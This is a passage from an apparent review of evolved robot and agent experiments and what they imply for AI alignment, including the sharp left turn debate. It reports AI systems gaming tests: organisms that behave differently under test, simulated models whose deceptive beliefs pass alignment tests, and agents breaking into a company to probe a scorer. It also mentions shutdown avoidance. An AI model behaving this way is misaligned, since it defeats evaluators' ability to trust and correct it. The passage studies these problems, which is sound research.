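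Zhang applied this to simulated soft robots made of square cells on a 5 × 5 grid. Some cells are actuators, which stretch and shrink. The full controller is a neural network that senses the body at every step and learns by reinforcement learning. The simple controller senses nothing and sends a wave through the body. At time *t*, it sets the length of the actuator at position (*x*, *y*), relative to its resting length, to

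1 + 0.5 sin(2π*ft* + *k*₁*x* + *k*₂*y* + φ)

For each body, the search tries 48 random settings of *f*, *k*₁, *k*₂ and φ and keeps the best. Zhang ran three such searches and averaged the results.

Two of the walking robots earned almost the same reward with their trained networks (10.58 and 10.60), but with the wave, one scored 5.93 and the other 2.12. Across 874 bodies, the reward with a trained network explained 39 per cent of the variation in the restricted score on flat ground, 33 per cent when the robot carried a box, and 10 per cent on a staircase. Measurements of body shape did not predict the restricted score.

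Zhang also tried even simpler controllers on 119 of the bodies. The median scores were:

| Controller | Flat ground | Carrying a box | Down a staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actuators held at one length | 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| All actuators pulsing together | 1.26 | 0.14 | 1.11 |
| Wave | 2.96 | 1.08 | 1.80 |
| Trained network | 6.81 | 1.06 | 3.62 |

On the box task, a wave with no sensory input did as well as a trained network, but the networks had not finished improving. When Zhang retrained eight walkers for 1.2 million steps instead of 300,000, their median reward rose from 4.36 to 9.26, so the table probably understates what a good network can add.

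The restricted score depends heavily on which simple controllers the experimenter allows. When Zhang timed the wave by each actuator's number in the program instead of its position, the two walkers swapped order, scoring 1.66 and 2.06. Across all the bodies, the rankings from the two kinds of wave correlated only moderately, between 0.50 and 0.63. No single figure therefore measures how much a body contributes, and Zhang recommends always reporting the set of controllers with the score.

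The protocol can help test whether a behaviour requires a goal, though it was not designed for this. A robot driven by the wave can't be pursuing a goal, because nothing it meets changes how it will move next. It still travels forward, so someone who saw only its path might conclude that it was trying to reach the end of the course. If a robot still performs a behaviour without any sensing, its controller doesn't need to represent the outcome of that behaviour. But a robot that fails without its senses doesn't necessarily represent the outcome, since it may have needed them only for balance.

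A body that walks under a simple controller is not necessarily more robust. Zhang compared bodies selected for their restricted score with bodies selected for reward, and found no reliable difference in how well they tolerated sensor noise, failed actuators or delays.

### Bodies that evolved in harder environments

*Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution*, by Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021), is the founding large study of which bodies help with new tasks. Its simulated animals have a spherical head and up to ten cylindrical limbs joined by motorised hinges. The left and right sides always match. Mutations add or remove limbs, change their size or density, or alter the joints. This design allows about 10¹⁸ different bodies, even with fewer than ten limbs.

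Each run started with 576 random bodies. Every agent learned to control its body by reinforcement learning over 5 million steps, and its fitness was its performance at the end. The program then repeatedly drew four agents at random, added a mutated copy of the fittest to the population, and removed the oldest agent in the population. The offspring inherited only the body and had to learn control from scratch. Each run tested about 4,000 bodies.

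Agents evolved in one of three environments. In the simplest, they ran across flat ground. In the second, they crossed hills, steps and rubble that changed in every episode. In the third, they crossed similar terrain while pushing a box to a target.

Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for them on eight other tasks. Four tasks tested agility by having the agents run back and forth, reach a random point, get past obstacles and explore an arena. Two tested stability, on a slope and in a hilly bowl, and two involved moving a box or a ball. Bodies from the box-pushing environment beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight tasks. Bodies from the varied terrain beat those from flat ground on five of the six agility and stability tasks, but the two groups did about equally well at moving objects. When the agents had only 1 million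 steps to learn, the bodies from both harder environments did better than those from flat ground on every task.

This is good evidence that the bodies affected performance, because no controller carried over from evolution. The comparison between environments is less reliable than it looks, because each environment's 50 results per task came from only ten bodies, each trained five times. Those ten bodies came from only three evolutionary runs, and bodies from the same run can share ancestors, so they are not independent.

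The transfer tasks also provide no evidence about inherited goals, because every new controller received a reward for the new task and so learned from scratch both what to pursue and how to move.

### Whether the bodies made learning faster

Gupta and colleagues also report a morphological Baldwin effect. In the usual Baldwin effect, learned behaviour becomes inborn, but here bodies evolved in ways that let each generation learn the behaviour sooner. Within ten generations, the average time agents took to reach a fixed level of fitness halved, even though agents were selected only for final performance.

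The researchers propose that evolution found bodies that were more stable and used less energy. Such bodies are easier to control, which helps both early in learning and at the end. In their data, agents that used less energy for the same reward also learned faster and ended up fitter. The researchers present these correlations as a partial explanation.

The measure of speed has a complication. A body with a higher ceiling passes any fixed level sooner, even if it takes just as long to approach its own best. Suppose an agent's performance after *t* steps is

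*F*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

where *F* is its ceiling and τ sets the pace of learning, and suppose a life lasts 3τ. An early ancestor ends its life at 0.95*F*. A descendant with twice the ceiling and the same τ reaches that level when 1 − e^(−*t*/τ) = 0.475, which is at 0.64τ, or about a fifth of its life.

This invented curve closely matches an example from Gupta and colleagues. An eighth-generation agent ended up performing twice as well as its first-generation ancestor, and reached the ancestor's final level in a fifth of the time. As they claim, behaviour that appeared late in the ancestor's life appeared early in the descendant's. But part of the halving in learning time may reflect higher final performance rather than a faster approach to it.

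### What later studies add

*Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* (2023) describes robots that inherited both bodies and controllers. The amount each robot improved through learning grew over the generations. In a control experiment, every newborn got a random body but kept its inherited controller, and the improvement still grew, though less steeply. Evolved bodies therefore contributed to the growth but did not account for all of it. Gupta and colleagues did not need this control because offspring in their 2021 study inherited no controller.

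The environment's effect on bodies may also depend on whether complexity is penalised. Auerbach and Bongard (2014), in *Environmental Influence on the Evolution of Morphological Complexity in Machines*, found that when it was, complex environments produced more complex bodies than a simple one did.

Other researchers have used the same space of bodies to test whether one controller can run robots it was not trained on. Engwegen, Horsch and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control*, trained controllers on 100 of these robots and tested them on others, including 70 with new arrangements of limbs. They describe a substantial gap in earlier methods between performance on familiar and unfamiliar robots. Giving the controller a memory for each limb improved its performance on unfamiliar robots in all four of their environments. So even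 when a body makes learning easy, a controller trained on one set of bodies may still do poorly on another.

Newer methods also search for bodies more efficiently. *Bridging Body and Brain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a method that learns 2.5 times as fast as earlier ones and performs 69 per cent better on average. These figures are for the tasks the robots were designed to do, so they don't show how the robots would cope with new ones.

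### Bodies that change during life

The animals in the 2021 study kept the same body for life. In *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, Bongard (2011) evolved controllers for simulated robots that began life with eel-like bodies and grew legs as they moved. The robots had to reach a light 20 metres away.

Evolution went through four phases. In the first, robots grew from the legless form to the upright, legged form over their whole lives. In the second, they finished growing two thirds of the way through their lives, and in the third, one third of the way through. In the last, they were upright from the start. Each phase ended when a controller got its robot to the light.

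Bongard ran 5,000 trials with four-legged and six-legged robots, five light positions and five versions of the procedure. For six-legged robots, growing legs produced a successful upright robot significantly faster than evolving upright robots from the beginning, at all five light positions. For four-legged robots, the difference was significant only at the position that required the sharpest turn.

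By contrast, changing the body between phases but not within a life made evolution slower than keeping the same body throughout. A controller that had only moved an eel-like body then had to move one with short legs, so the same commands produced different sensor readings. A controller that had already worked throughout a robot's growth had no unfamiliar body to control in the next phase, and only had to keep the robot balanced on its legs for longer.

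The robots whose ancestors had grown legs also coped better with disturbances in their environment. All the robots in the final phase had the same upright body, so the extra robustness must have come from their controllers. Bongard attributes it to the ancestors' need to keep moving towards the light in many different bodies.

Later results on changing bodies are mixed. *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots* describes two studies of soft robots whose bodies changed during their lifetimes. Only one found that the change helped evolution. In *How morphological development can guide evolution*, Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard (2018) found that evolution can discover bodies that keep working when their control changes. This is another route to robustness, distinct from evolving controllers that work in different bodies.

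### One controller for many bodies

An experimenter can also vary the body between generations and require one controller to cope with all the variants. In *Evolving generalist controllers to handle a wide range of morphological variations*, Triebold and Yaman (2023) compared controllers evolved on 1, 16, 25, 49 or 64 bodies. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart and walking with three kinds of simulated robot. The bodies differed in two measurements, such as the length and mass of the pole or the lengths of the upper and lower leg. The controllers received no information about which body they were controlling and did not learn during their lifetimes.

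The program tested each generation of controllers on a single body, then tested the best one on the whole training set and kept it if its average score was the highest so far. If progress stalled, the program set aside the bodies on which the controller did unusually badly and evolved a separate controller for them. Some of the "generalists" are therefore small sets of controllers, each used for part of the range of bodies.

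Triebold and Yaman ran each set-up 30 times. They tested the results on the standard body, on bodies close to the training set, and on a fixed, wider range. The table compares the two extremes, with average scores for the standard body where they give them and median scores for the wider range:

| Task | Standard body: evolved on 1 | Standard body: evolved on 64 | Wider range: evolved on 1 | Wider range: evolved on 64 |
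|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | close to the maximum | close to the maximum | 420 | 765 |
| Bipedal Walker | higher | lower | −9 | 140 |
| Ant (four legs) | 1,482 | 562 | 132 | 1,507 |
| Walker2D (two legs) | 2,420 | 843 | 203 | 729 |

Specialists did better than generalists on the body they had evolved for, but worse across the range. The size of the trade-off depended on the task. Pole balancing was easy enough for one controller to learn on many bodies with little loss. Controllers that evolved on 64 bodies handled 69 per cent of the wider range adequately, compared with 37 per cent for specialists. Generalising was much harder in Walker2D, where even the best generalists handled fewer than 30 bodies adequately.

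Scores are hard to compare between bodies because a taller robot takes longer steps and scores more for the same skill. Ants that evolved on 64 bodies appear to do almost three times as well across the wider range as on the standard body, but these scores are not adjusted for size, as Triebold and Yaman acknowledge and suggest doing. The set of nearby bodies also grew with the training set, so the nearby bodies used for testing differed between controllers trained on more bodies and those trained on fewer. The comparison of specialists and generalists on the fixed range avoids this second problem.

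The order of the bodies also affected generalisation. On the pole and Bipedal Walker tasks, controllers generalised best when evolution went through the 64 bodies in order, with small changes from one to the next. Picking bodies at random worked less well, and a random walk with large steps through the range worked worst. This fits Bongard's finding that sudden changes of body disrupt a controller, but the researchers here did not separate the effect of step size from that of how often each body appeared.

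### Snakes and experts

Requiring one controller to serve every body can make both controller and bodies too cautious. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ECo-MoE*, tried a compromise. Their robots have internal skeletons surrounded by soft tissue, and a genome of 512 numbers describes each body. Four small neural networks, called experts, propose actions, and a further component uses the robot's genome to decide how much weight each expert gets:

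π(*a* | *s*, *z*) = Σ *w*ₖ(*z*) πₖ(*a* | *s*)

Here πₖ(*a* | *s*) is the probability that expert *k* assigns to action *a* when the robot's sensors read *s*, and *w*ₖ(*z*) is that expert's weight for a robot with genome *z*. Similar bodies can share an expert, and evolution can produce a new kind of body without worsening control of the old ones.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared this with a single large network in three environments, with five runs in each. The robots with four experts evolved significantly higher fitness on ground full of potholes and on flat ground where robots lost reward for letting their bodies sag. Extra capacity does not explain the difference, because the four experts together had slightly fewer parameters than the single network (2.39 million against 2.56 million).

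On flat ground with a reward for displacement alone, the experts made no significant difference. With either controller, the population converged on "snakes", which are fast and easy to control, and such similar bodies left little for separate experts to specialise in.

Gupta and colleagues had seen the same tendency. They ended an episode whenever an agent's head dropped below half its original height, because otherwise almost all agents immediately fell over and moved like snakes. Like Sims's towers, the snake-like agents show what can evolve when a score rewards distance without requiring the use of legs. Unlike the towers, they keep moving, so whether they count as specification gaming depends on whether the designer wanted a walking robot or just a fast one.

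A harder environment can remove this shortcut by changing which bodies and skills succeed, but the robots that evolved in the pothole runs were still rewarded for displacement. The comparison doesn't show whether they were heading for a place, a direction or anything else.

### The reality gap

Robots evolved in simulation often face another change when someone builds them. The usual approach, as Bongard and Lipson (2014) describe it, is to evolve a population in simulation and then build the most capable or interesting robots. The loss of performance that can follow is called the reality gap. It arises because a simulator only approximates friction, motor response, sensor noise and much else, and evolution may come to rely on the errors. In an extreme case, Cheney's vibrating robots drew energy from an error in how the simulator handled collisions, a source they would not have on a real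 floor.

Building a robot that evolved in simulation tests whether its behaviour generalises beyond the simulator, its training environment. Suppose a simulated robot reaches a light 20 metres away by following a fixed route. If the real robot's feet slip and it sets off 10 degrees to one side, it will end up about 3.5 metres from the light. A robot that steers by the light can correct the error, so the slip could reveal a difference between two robots that behaved the same way in simulation.

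Failure in the real world is harder to interpret than failure in a cue-conflict test, because moving to the real world changes friction, sensing, timing and lighting all at once, while the test changes only one relationship. If the robot ends up in the wrong place, it may have followed a proxy, or a weak motor may have pulled it off course.

These studies provide little evidence from hardware. Bongard built one four-legged robot that walked while rising from a prone to an upright stance. After he found a working gait, he could remove the motors that raised the robot and use the same gait upright. This shows that such a gait can work on a physical robot, but not that the robustness measured in simulation carries over.

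Gupta and colleagues used standard simulator settings that other researchers had successfully used for transfer to physical robots, but their agents received the shape of the ground and the position of the box directly. A physical robot would have to work these out from camera images. Zhang tested the wave-driven gaits with simulated faults, including errors of up to 30 per cent in the strength of individual actuators, and the gaits kept 95 to 99 per cent of their scores. The test did not vary friction, gravity, stiffness or mass. Triebold and Yaman suggest that generalist controllers could help with transfer from simulation to physical robots, but they tested only in simulation. They also always changed both sides of a body equally, so none of their robots had just one damaged leg.

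### Testing the goal along with the skill

Nearly all of these tests change the conditions in which an agent performs a task but give it only one plausible thing to pursue. A robot that walks forward with an unfamiliar body has kept a skill, but its path looks the same whether it is heading for a place, following a direction or moving its legs in a rhythm that happens to push it forward.

Even Bongard's robots, which evolved to reach a light, could have done so without seeking it. The light stayed in one place throughout each trial, so a gait that curved left by the correct amount would have reached it. The robots had light sensors and may well have evolved to use them. Moving the light to the right and changing nothing else would show whether they did.

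Gupta and colleagues' box-pushing environment has a similar ambiguity. The target was always further forward than the box, so pushing the box forward usually brought it closer to the target. We could freeze a trained controller and put the target behind the box. If the agent still pushed the box forward, it might have learned the wrong goal, or it might never have learned to walk round a box and push it back. To tell these apart, we would need to know how much extra training the agent needs to push a box backwards.

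A better experiment would vary bodies and cues separately. Suppose researchers evolve legged robots to reach a humming charger. One group of populations evolves in a single body and the other in 64 different bodies. In half of each group's populations, a lamp is always over the charger, while in the other half it is sometimes elsewhere. The researchers then freeze all the controllers, put them in unfamiliar bodies and run the cue-conflict test, which measures how often a robot can reach either the lamp or the charger and which one it chooses.

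One measure could easily improve without the other. For example, out of 100 unfamiliar bodies, specialists might reach either the lamp or the charger in 30 and generalists in 90. If the lamp was always over the charger during evolution, both groups might choose the lamp four times out of five. The specialists would then reach the lamp 24 times and the charger 6 times, and the generalists 72 and 18 times. A study that counted only successful walking would show a large improvement, even though evolving on many bodies had tripled the number of robots that competently reach the lamp, which is the wrong place.

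Varying leg length probably wouldn't affect this choice, because long and short legs serve both goals equally well, but varying the sensors could. If the light sensor is dead in half of the carts during evolution, while the lamp stays over the charger, selection now favours following the hum. The light cart, (0.7, −0.1), scores 6 metres with a working light sensor and −1 with a dead one, an average of 2.5. The hum cart, (0.1, 0.5), scores 6 and 5, an average of 5.5.

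If the microphone is dead in half of the carts instead, the light cart reaches the charger and stops there with either body, scoring the maximum of 6. The hum cart scores 6 with a working microphone but only 1 with a dead one, an average of 3.5. Varied bodies can therefore help determine which goal evolves, but they favour the cue that the agents can sense most reliably, which may not be the one the designer intended.

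## What the results can say about AI systems trained by other means

People have long used evolution in arguments about advanced AI, but they nearly always cite human evolution, which nobody can rerun. The simulated experiments can test some steps in those arguments. However, developers train most modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights of one network instead of breeding a population. A finding about evolved agents applies to such systems only if it doesn't depend on something specific to evolution.

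### The argument from human evolution

Natural selection favoured genes that raised our ancestors' inclusive genetic fitness, roughly their success at passing on their genes, including copies carried by relatives they helped. Yet people use contraception, and few arrange their lives to spread their genes. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "inner alignment problem" for the general difficulty of making a system's mesa-objective, the objective used in its own internal search, match the objective used to train it.

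Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), bases a forecast about AI on human evolution. Apes couldn't reason about fitness, so they ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. Their descendants learned to reason about fitness, but they kept the old motives and invented condoms. Soares expects AI systems to reach a similar point, which he calls a "sharp left turn", when their abilities would start to work far outside the conditions of their training but the good behaviour they had learned would break down.

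He expects this because he thinks skills and goals generalise differently. Many kinds of training push systems towards the same accurate ways of thinking, since false beliefs make plans fail whatever the system's goal is. Nothing similar pushes a system's goals towards those of its designers. A capable system with almost any goal also has a reason to avoid shutdown, so greater ability can undermine the restraints its designers trained into it.

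The simulated experiments support the premise that selection for one thing can produce agents that pursue another. In the boxes world, the reward function that led to the most meals also rewarded agents for opening boxes, and Batali and Grundy's motivation systems evolved useful distortions. The experiments offer much less support for the prediction that skills will carry over to new conditions while goals do not. Testing this prediction would require measuring both skills and goals in the same frozen agents. Shkolnikov came closest by moving the food in the Petri dish, but did not record how long the agents stayed at the old source.

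In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Soares hopes nobody disputes that people regularly sacrifice fitness for other things. He considers it more controversial that the future would be poor if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness. Evolved walkers and foragers provide no evidence on the second claim, because it depends on what a very capable system would do with its other values.

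### Whether evolution had a target

Kaj Sotala denies that evolution optimised people for fitness at all, in an essay that Steven Byrnes discusses in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), his review of the dispute. If a moth breeder lets only the palest moths breed, genes for paleness spread and so have high fitness, but the breeder was selecting for paleness. Fitness only measures how strongly she favoured it. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) also argues that fitness measures the intensity of selection, under each of the four definitions it examines.

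In nature, the traits that selection favours keep changing. For example, bacteria that produce a toxin and its antidote do well while their neighbours are vulnerable. Once all the survivors are immune, producing the toxin wastes energy, and selection favours bacteria that don't produce it. Sotala argues that people still want most of the things selection favoured their ancestors for seeking, including food, sex and children. He thinks an AI system should be more likely than a human to do what it was selected to do, because its developer can keep the selection criterion constant.

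Floreano and colleagues' signalling robots fit Sotala's description of evolution. The scoring rule never changed, but selection first favoured robots that approached blue light and then, because so many did, robots that shone blue light away from the food. When agents compete, a constant scoring rule can favour different traits at different times.

His conclusion about AI is less well supported. In the boxes world, the fitness measure was constant, but the best reward still differed from it. The CoinRun agents also trained on a constant reward for collecting the coin, but they learned to run to the right. A constant criterion doesn't prevent agents from learning a proxy if the proxy and the goal always coincide during training.

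Byrnes answers Sotala with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago and wants each to have high genetic fitness. She gives them a taste for sugar, an aversion to pain and other sensible drives, tests them in Africa, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, the drives are still there, as Sotala says. But people take drugs to reduce their appetite and explore video games instead of their surroundings, and men don't spend their life savings on the chance to be sperm donors. Byrnes thinks much of this would surprise Ev.

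Sotala and Byrnes largely agree about the facts, but Sotala emphasises that the drives have lasted, while Byrnes emphasises how much their effects have changed. The effects matter more to an AI developer, because a drive she understands well can still lead to behaviour she never considered. A simple, though untested, example would be an agent that kept opening empty boxes while food grew elsewhere.

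### Whether each generation is a new training run

Quintin Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), accepts that human values differ from genetic fitness but denies that this tells us anything about AI. He argues that evolution shaped a brain that learns, with some built-in rewards, and that each person's values then came from learning. Someone who loves ice cream today is a new instance of that learning system, trained in a world with ice cream, not one trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. Goal misgeneralisation requires a single trained system to meet new conditions, so in Pope's view the human case is not an example of it.

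Pope argues that to repeat evolution's mistake, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective didn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company fitting landmines as hubcaps, since other manufacturers could learn almost nothing from the explosions.

Pope explains the sudden growth of human abilities in a similar way. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Before culture, all of that learning was lost at death. Even if people pass on only one part in 10,000 of what they learn, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Pope sees no comparable waste of learning in AI training. The simulated experiments don't test this explanation. The closest they come is Lamarckian inheritance, which helped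 Mclean's agents in a stable world, but those agents had no science or technology to build on.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), objects that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases. We often learn from comparing two cases even when we understand why something happened in one and know that the cause doesn't apply directly to the other.

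Pope's distinction between a fresh learner and a transferred agent helps sort the experiments. Sorg and colleagues and Metoyer both gave old rewards to new agents in changed worlds, which is how Pope describes the human case. Sorg and colleagues' rewards still worked, but Metoyer's failed once agents could satisfy every need by pressing a button. An inherited reward can therefore fail even when every agent learns from scratch in the new world. But Metoyer's agents mostly lost competence, whereas people who use contraception remain competent and pursue other aims.

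The clearest evidence about transferred agents comes from CoinRun, where agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, without generations or inherited drives, still competently pursued the wrong goal. Pope's objection considerably weakens the argument from human evolution, but the evidence for goal misgeneralisation doesn't depend on that argument.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor match for AI training. He prefers to compare the genome to the program that a developer writes, and a lifetime of learning to training. This puts developers in Ev's position. People went on learning after she left, and their discoveries gave them options she had not foreseen. Byrnes expects that future AI systems will also generate ideas, keep those that work and build on them without help, and so change their own circumstances. Experiments and logic would correct their beliefs, but nothing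 comparable would correct their values. He wrote that publicly available models could not yet develop ideas in this way to any significant degree.

Byrnes also sets out the opposite view, which he attributes to Pope and Beren Millidge. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who has no idea how to make a super-plague can still be against making one. An AI system that learned such preferences could apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do. Developers can also supervise their systems, whereas Ev was away for 100,000 years. Byrnes considers this an important difference, but doubts that people will stay involved in every step once systems can make progress alone.

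The agents on Bejjani and colleagues' beach changed their world, sometimes fatally, but they could not learn, and the fatal changes came from a lack of competence. Bailey's Ents revised their rewards through experience, but Bailey introduced the new challenges himself. Neither experiment shows whether good values would last through a long period in which agents kept learning and changing their surroundings.

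### Whether humans are an evolutionary success

Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), argues that human evolution is an example of successful alignment. He measures success by something like the number of copies of a species' genes, and puts the human score at more than 10,000 times that of a typical great ape species. In his view, it doesn't matter that few individuals consciously pursue fitness, because a mixture of imperfect drives has kept the species reproducing. He adds that if intelligence usually broke the link with reproduction, we should find ruins of other clever species that died out. He acknowledges that we could not be here to discuss it if our own species had failed.

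One commenter on Cannell's essay replies that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, whatever happens to the size of the population. For example, carriers of a gene might leave 5 per cent more offspring than their neighbours but damage the shared environment, so that everyone has 10 per cent fewer offspring once the whole population carries the gene. The gene would still spread at every stage. By the end, each organism would leave 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945 times as many offspring as its ancestors did, and a population that was only just replacing itself would start to shrink.

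Floreano and colleagues' experiment supports this reply. Signalling made colonies do worse when unrelated robots competed as individuals, and better when selection acted on whole colonies. Cannell answers that selection also acts on groups and species. That is true, but how far this protects the total depends on how strong selection is at each level.

A large population also doesn't show what its members will pursue later. *A lot of people want kids*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that people care about proxies such as love, family and children, not about genes. Whenever technology has offered people more of what they like, such as sex without reproduction, they have taken it. Nobody can yet give up their genome for a longer and healthier life, but Yudkowsky and Soares think this is physically possible.

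Byrnes asks how Ev would feel if people replaced their DNA with a different molecule that protected them from cancer. If she wanted genes to survive, whatever molecule carried them, she might be pleased, but if she wanted DNA in particular, she would be appalled. Either goal could have led her to design the same ancient humans. Human history so far doesn't show which goal she had, just as a cart's behaviour on the original track doesn't show whether it seeks the lamp or the charger.

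Ackley and Littman's population lasted a long time before shielding contributed to its extinction, which is a reason not to infer sound goals from past success. Researchers could test Cannell's argument about missing ruins by running many such populations and recording how often they die out after their members become much better at learning.

### Evolution and gradient descent compared

Gradient descent starts from a measure of error, called the loss. It calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then changes all the weights at once in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

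new θ = θ − η∇*L*(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, *L* is the loss, ∇*L* lists how sensitive the loss is to each weight, and η sets the size of the step. Pope calls methods that use a system's internal workings in this way white-box optimisation. He argues that they control a system better than black-box methods, even when the person using them doesn't understand the system. Evolution is a black-box method, since it uses only information about which agents reproduced.

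| | Simulated evolution | Gradient descent on human text | Gradient descent on reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Genomes, which can encode weights, rewards, learning rules and bodies | The network's weights | The network's weights |
| What guides each update | Which agents reproduced | The actual next word at each point in the text | The reward that followed the agent's actions |
| What happens to learning | Offspring usually don't inherit it | It accumulates in the weights | It accumulates in the weights |
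| Competition | Between members of a population | None within a training run | None, unless agents train together |
| Starting point | Usually random genomes | Usually random weights | For a language model, a network already trained on text |

Training methods differ greatly in how much information is behind each update. In the cart example, two of four candidates become parents in each generation. There are six possible pairs, so each generation provides at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits. For a language model with 50,000 possible next words, each word of text can provide up to log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits. In reinforcement learning, a pass or fail at the end of a long task provides at most 1 bit. Reinforcement learning can therefore receive as little information as evolution, although it still uses that information to adjust every weight.

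More information doesn't help if it fits both the goal and the proxy. On the original track, a cart moves 10(*a* + *b*) metres towards the charger in ten seconds, unless it gets there sooner. If we train it by gradient descent from (0, 0), the two weights rise together and stop at (0.3, 0.3). This is the equal cart, which stays still when placed halfway between a lamp and a charger. Suppose the light sensor reads ±2 instead of ±1. The cart then moves 10(2*a* + *b*) metres, so *a* rises twice as fast as *b*, and training stops at (0.24, 0.12). With the lamp on the right and the charger on the left, this cart's velocity is 0.24 × 2 − 0.12 = 0.36, so it drives to the lamp.

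Evolution could have produced any pair of weights that earned a full score, while gradient descent favoured the stronger signal. Evolved agents are therefore a poor guide to which proxy a system trained by gradient descent will learn. But under either method, a perfect score can be compatible with more than one goal, as CoinRun also shows.

The findings on specification gaming carry over easily to AI systems trained by other means. Krakovna and colleagues' robot arm exploited a reward the same way Sims's towers exploited a fitness measure. A method that improves agents faster may also find such loopholes sooner.

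The findings on evolved rewards apply less well to AI systems trained by other means, because developers usually choose the reward or loss themselves. The findings are more relevant when a developer uses a program to search for rewards. They would also be relevant if gradient descent produced a network with its own objective, as Hubinger and colleagues worry it could, but experiments with evolved rewards can't show how often that happens.

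Some errors that selection leaves uncorrected would also survive gradient descent. In Batali and Grundy's worlds, an evaluation can be badly wrong about states that agents never visit, and gradient descent has no data from such states either. Shielding carries over only in part. Gradient descent also doesn't correct a part of a network that no longer affects the loss, but it mostly leaves that part unchanged, whereas mutations keep damaging shielded genes.

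The Baldwin effect has no close equivalent in ordinary training, because each update is stored directly in the weights and nothing has to become inborn. Language models do have a second, temporary kind of learning. Byrnes notes that they can build on ideas within a context window, the limited stretch of text a model can use at one time, without changing their weights. Training a model to learn well within a conversation therefore produces a system with two levels of learning, a little like an animal that inherits the ability to learn.

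Harmful changes that make later success possible, such as the mutation in Ferguson and Ofria's experiment, are probably less important in gradient descent, which normally takes small steps that reduce the loss. Varied training should help in both evolution and gradient descent if it separates the goal from the proxy, as it did in CoinRun. Results about leg length have little bearing on language models, but the carts with dead sensors illustrate the more general point that training favours the most reliable cue.

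The signalling robots are more relevant when agents train together, or when developers test several models and build on those that pass, than in a training run that changes a single network, where they have no counterpart. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated selection among tested models, treating each model as only a collection of beliefs. Each belief had a score on an alignment test and a separate true value. Harmful beliefs that tested well could take over even when test scores tracked true value closely, and deception fell substantially only when the simulation combined improving evaluators, changing tests and mutation. Ofria's digital organisms showed a similar effect in a richer system when they evolved to stop replicating under test conditions.

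Pretraining on human text may be the most important difference. Evolved agents usually start from random genomes, which contain no information about what their designer wants. A language model has been trained on a great many descriptions of what people want, and later training could link its behaviour to the intended goal instead of a crude cue. A commenter on Byrnes's review points out that these descriptions are a far more detailed specification than Ev's handful of drives. This difference substantially weakens any inference from simple evolved agents to language models.

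Soares would reply that understanding a goal is different from having it. He doesn't think a model's good answers to moral questions are much evidence about its motives. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but this doesn't make an enhanced chimpanzee more likely to replace its hunger with a deliberate pursuit of fitness. The simulated experiments can't settle this, because their agents didn't start with a concept of the intended goal. Work on pretrained models shows that a small amount of further training can have wide effects. Eicher notes, for example, that fine-tuning on maliciously written code can make a model broadly misaligned.

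### Goals in recently trained agents

Abdel Sadek and colleagues (2025) and Brown and Young (2026) found proxy goals and outdated preferences in agents that had not evolved. But these were small agents in simple worlds, where researchers could control what the agents saw and test them repeatedly.

It is harder to establish what more capable agents are pursuing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. An agent might want to understand a scorer out of something like curiosity, or because this would help it get a higher score. To help distinguish these motives, researchers could let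 agents in a sealed environment inspect a scorer after their final score was fixed. Agents that only wanted a higher score would then have little reason to look.
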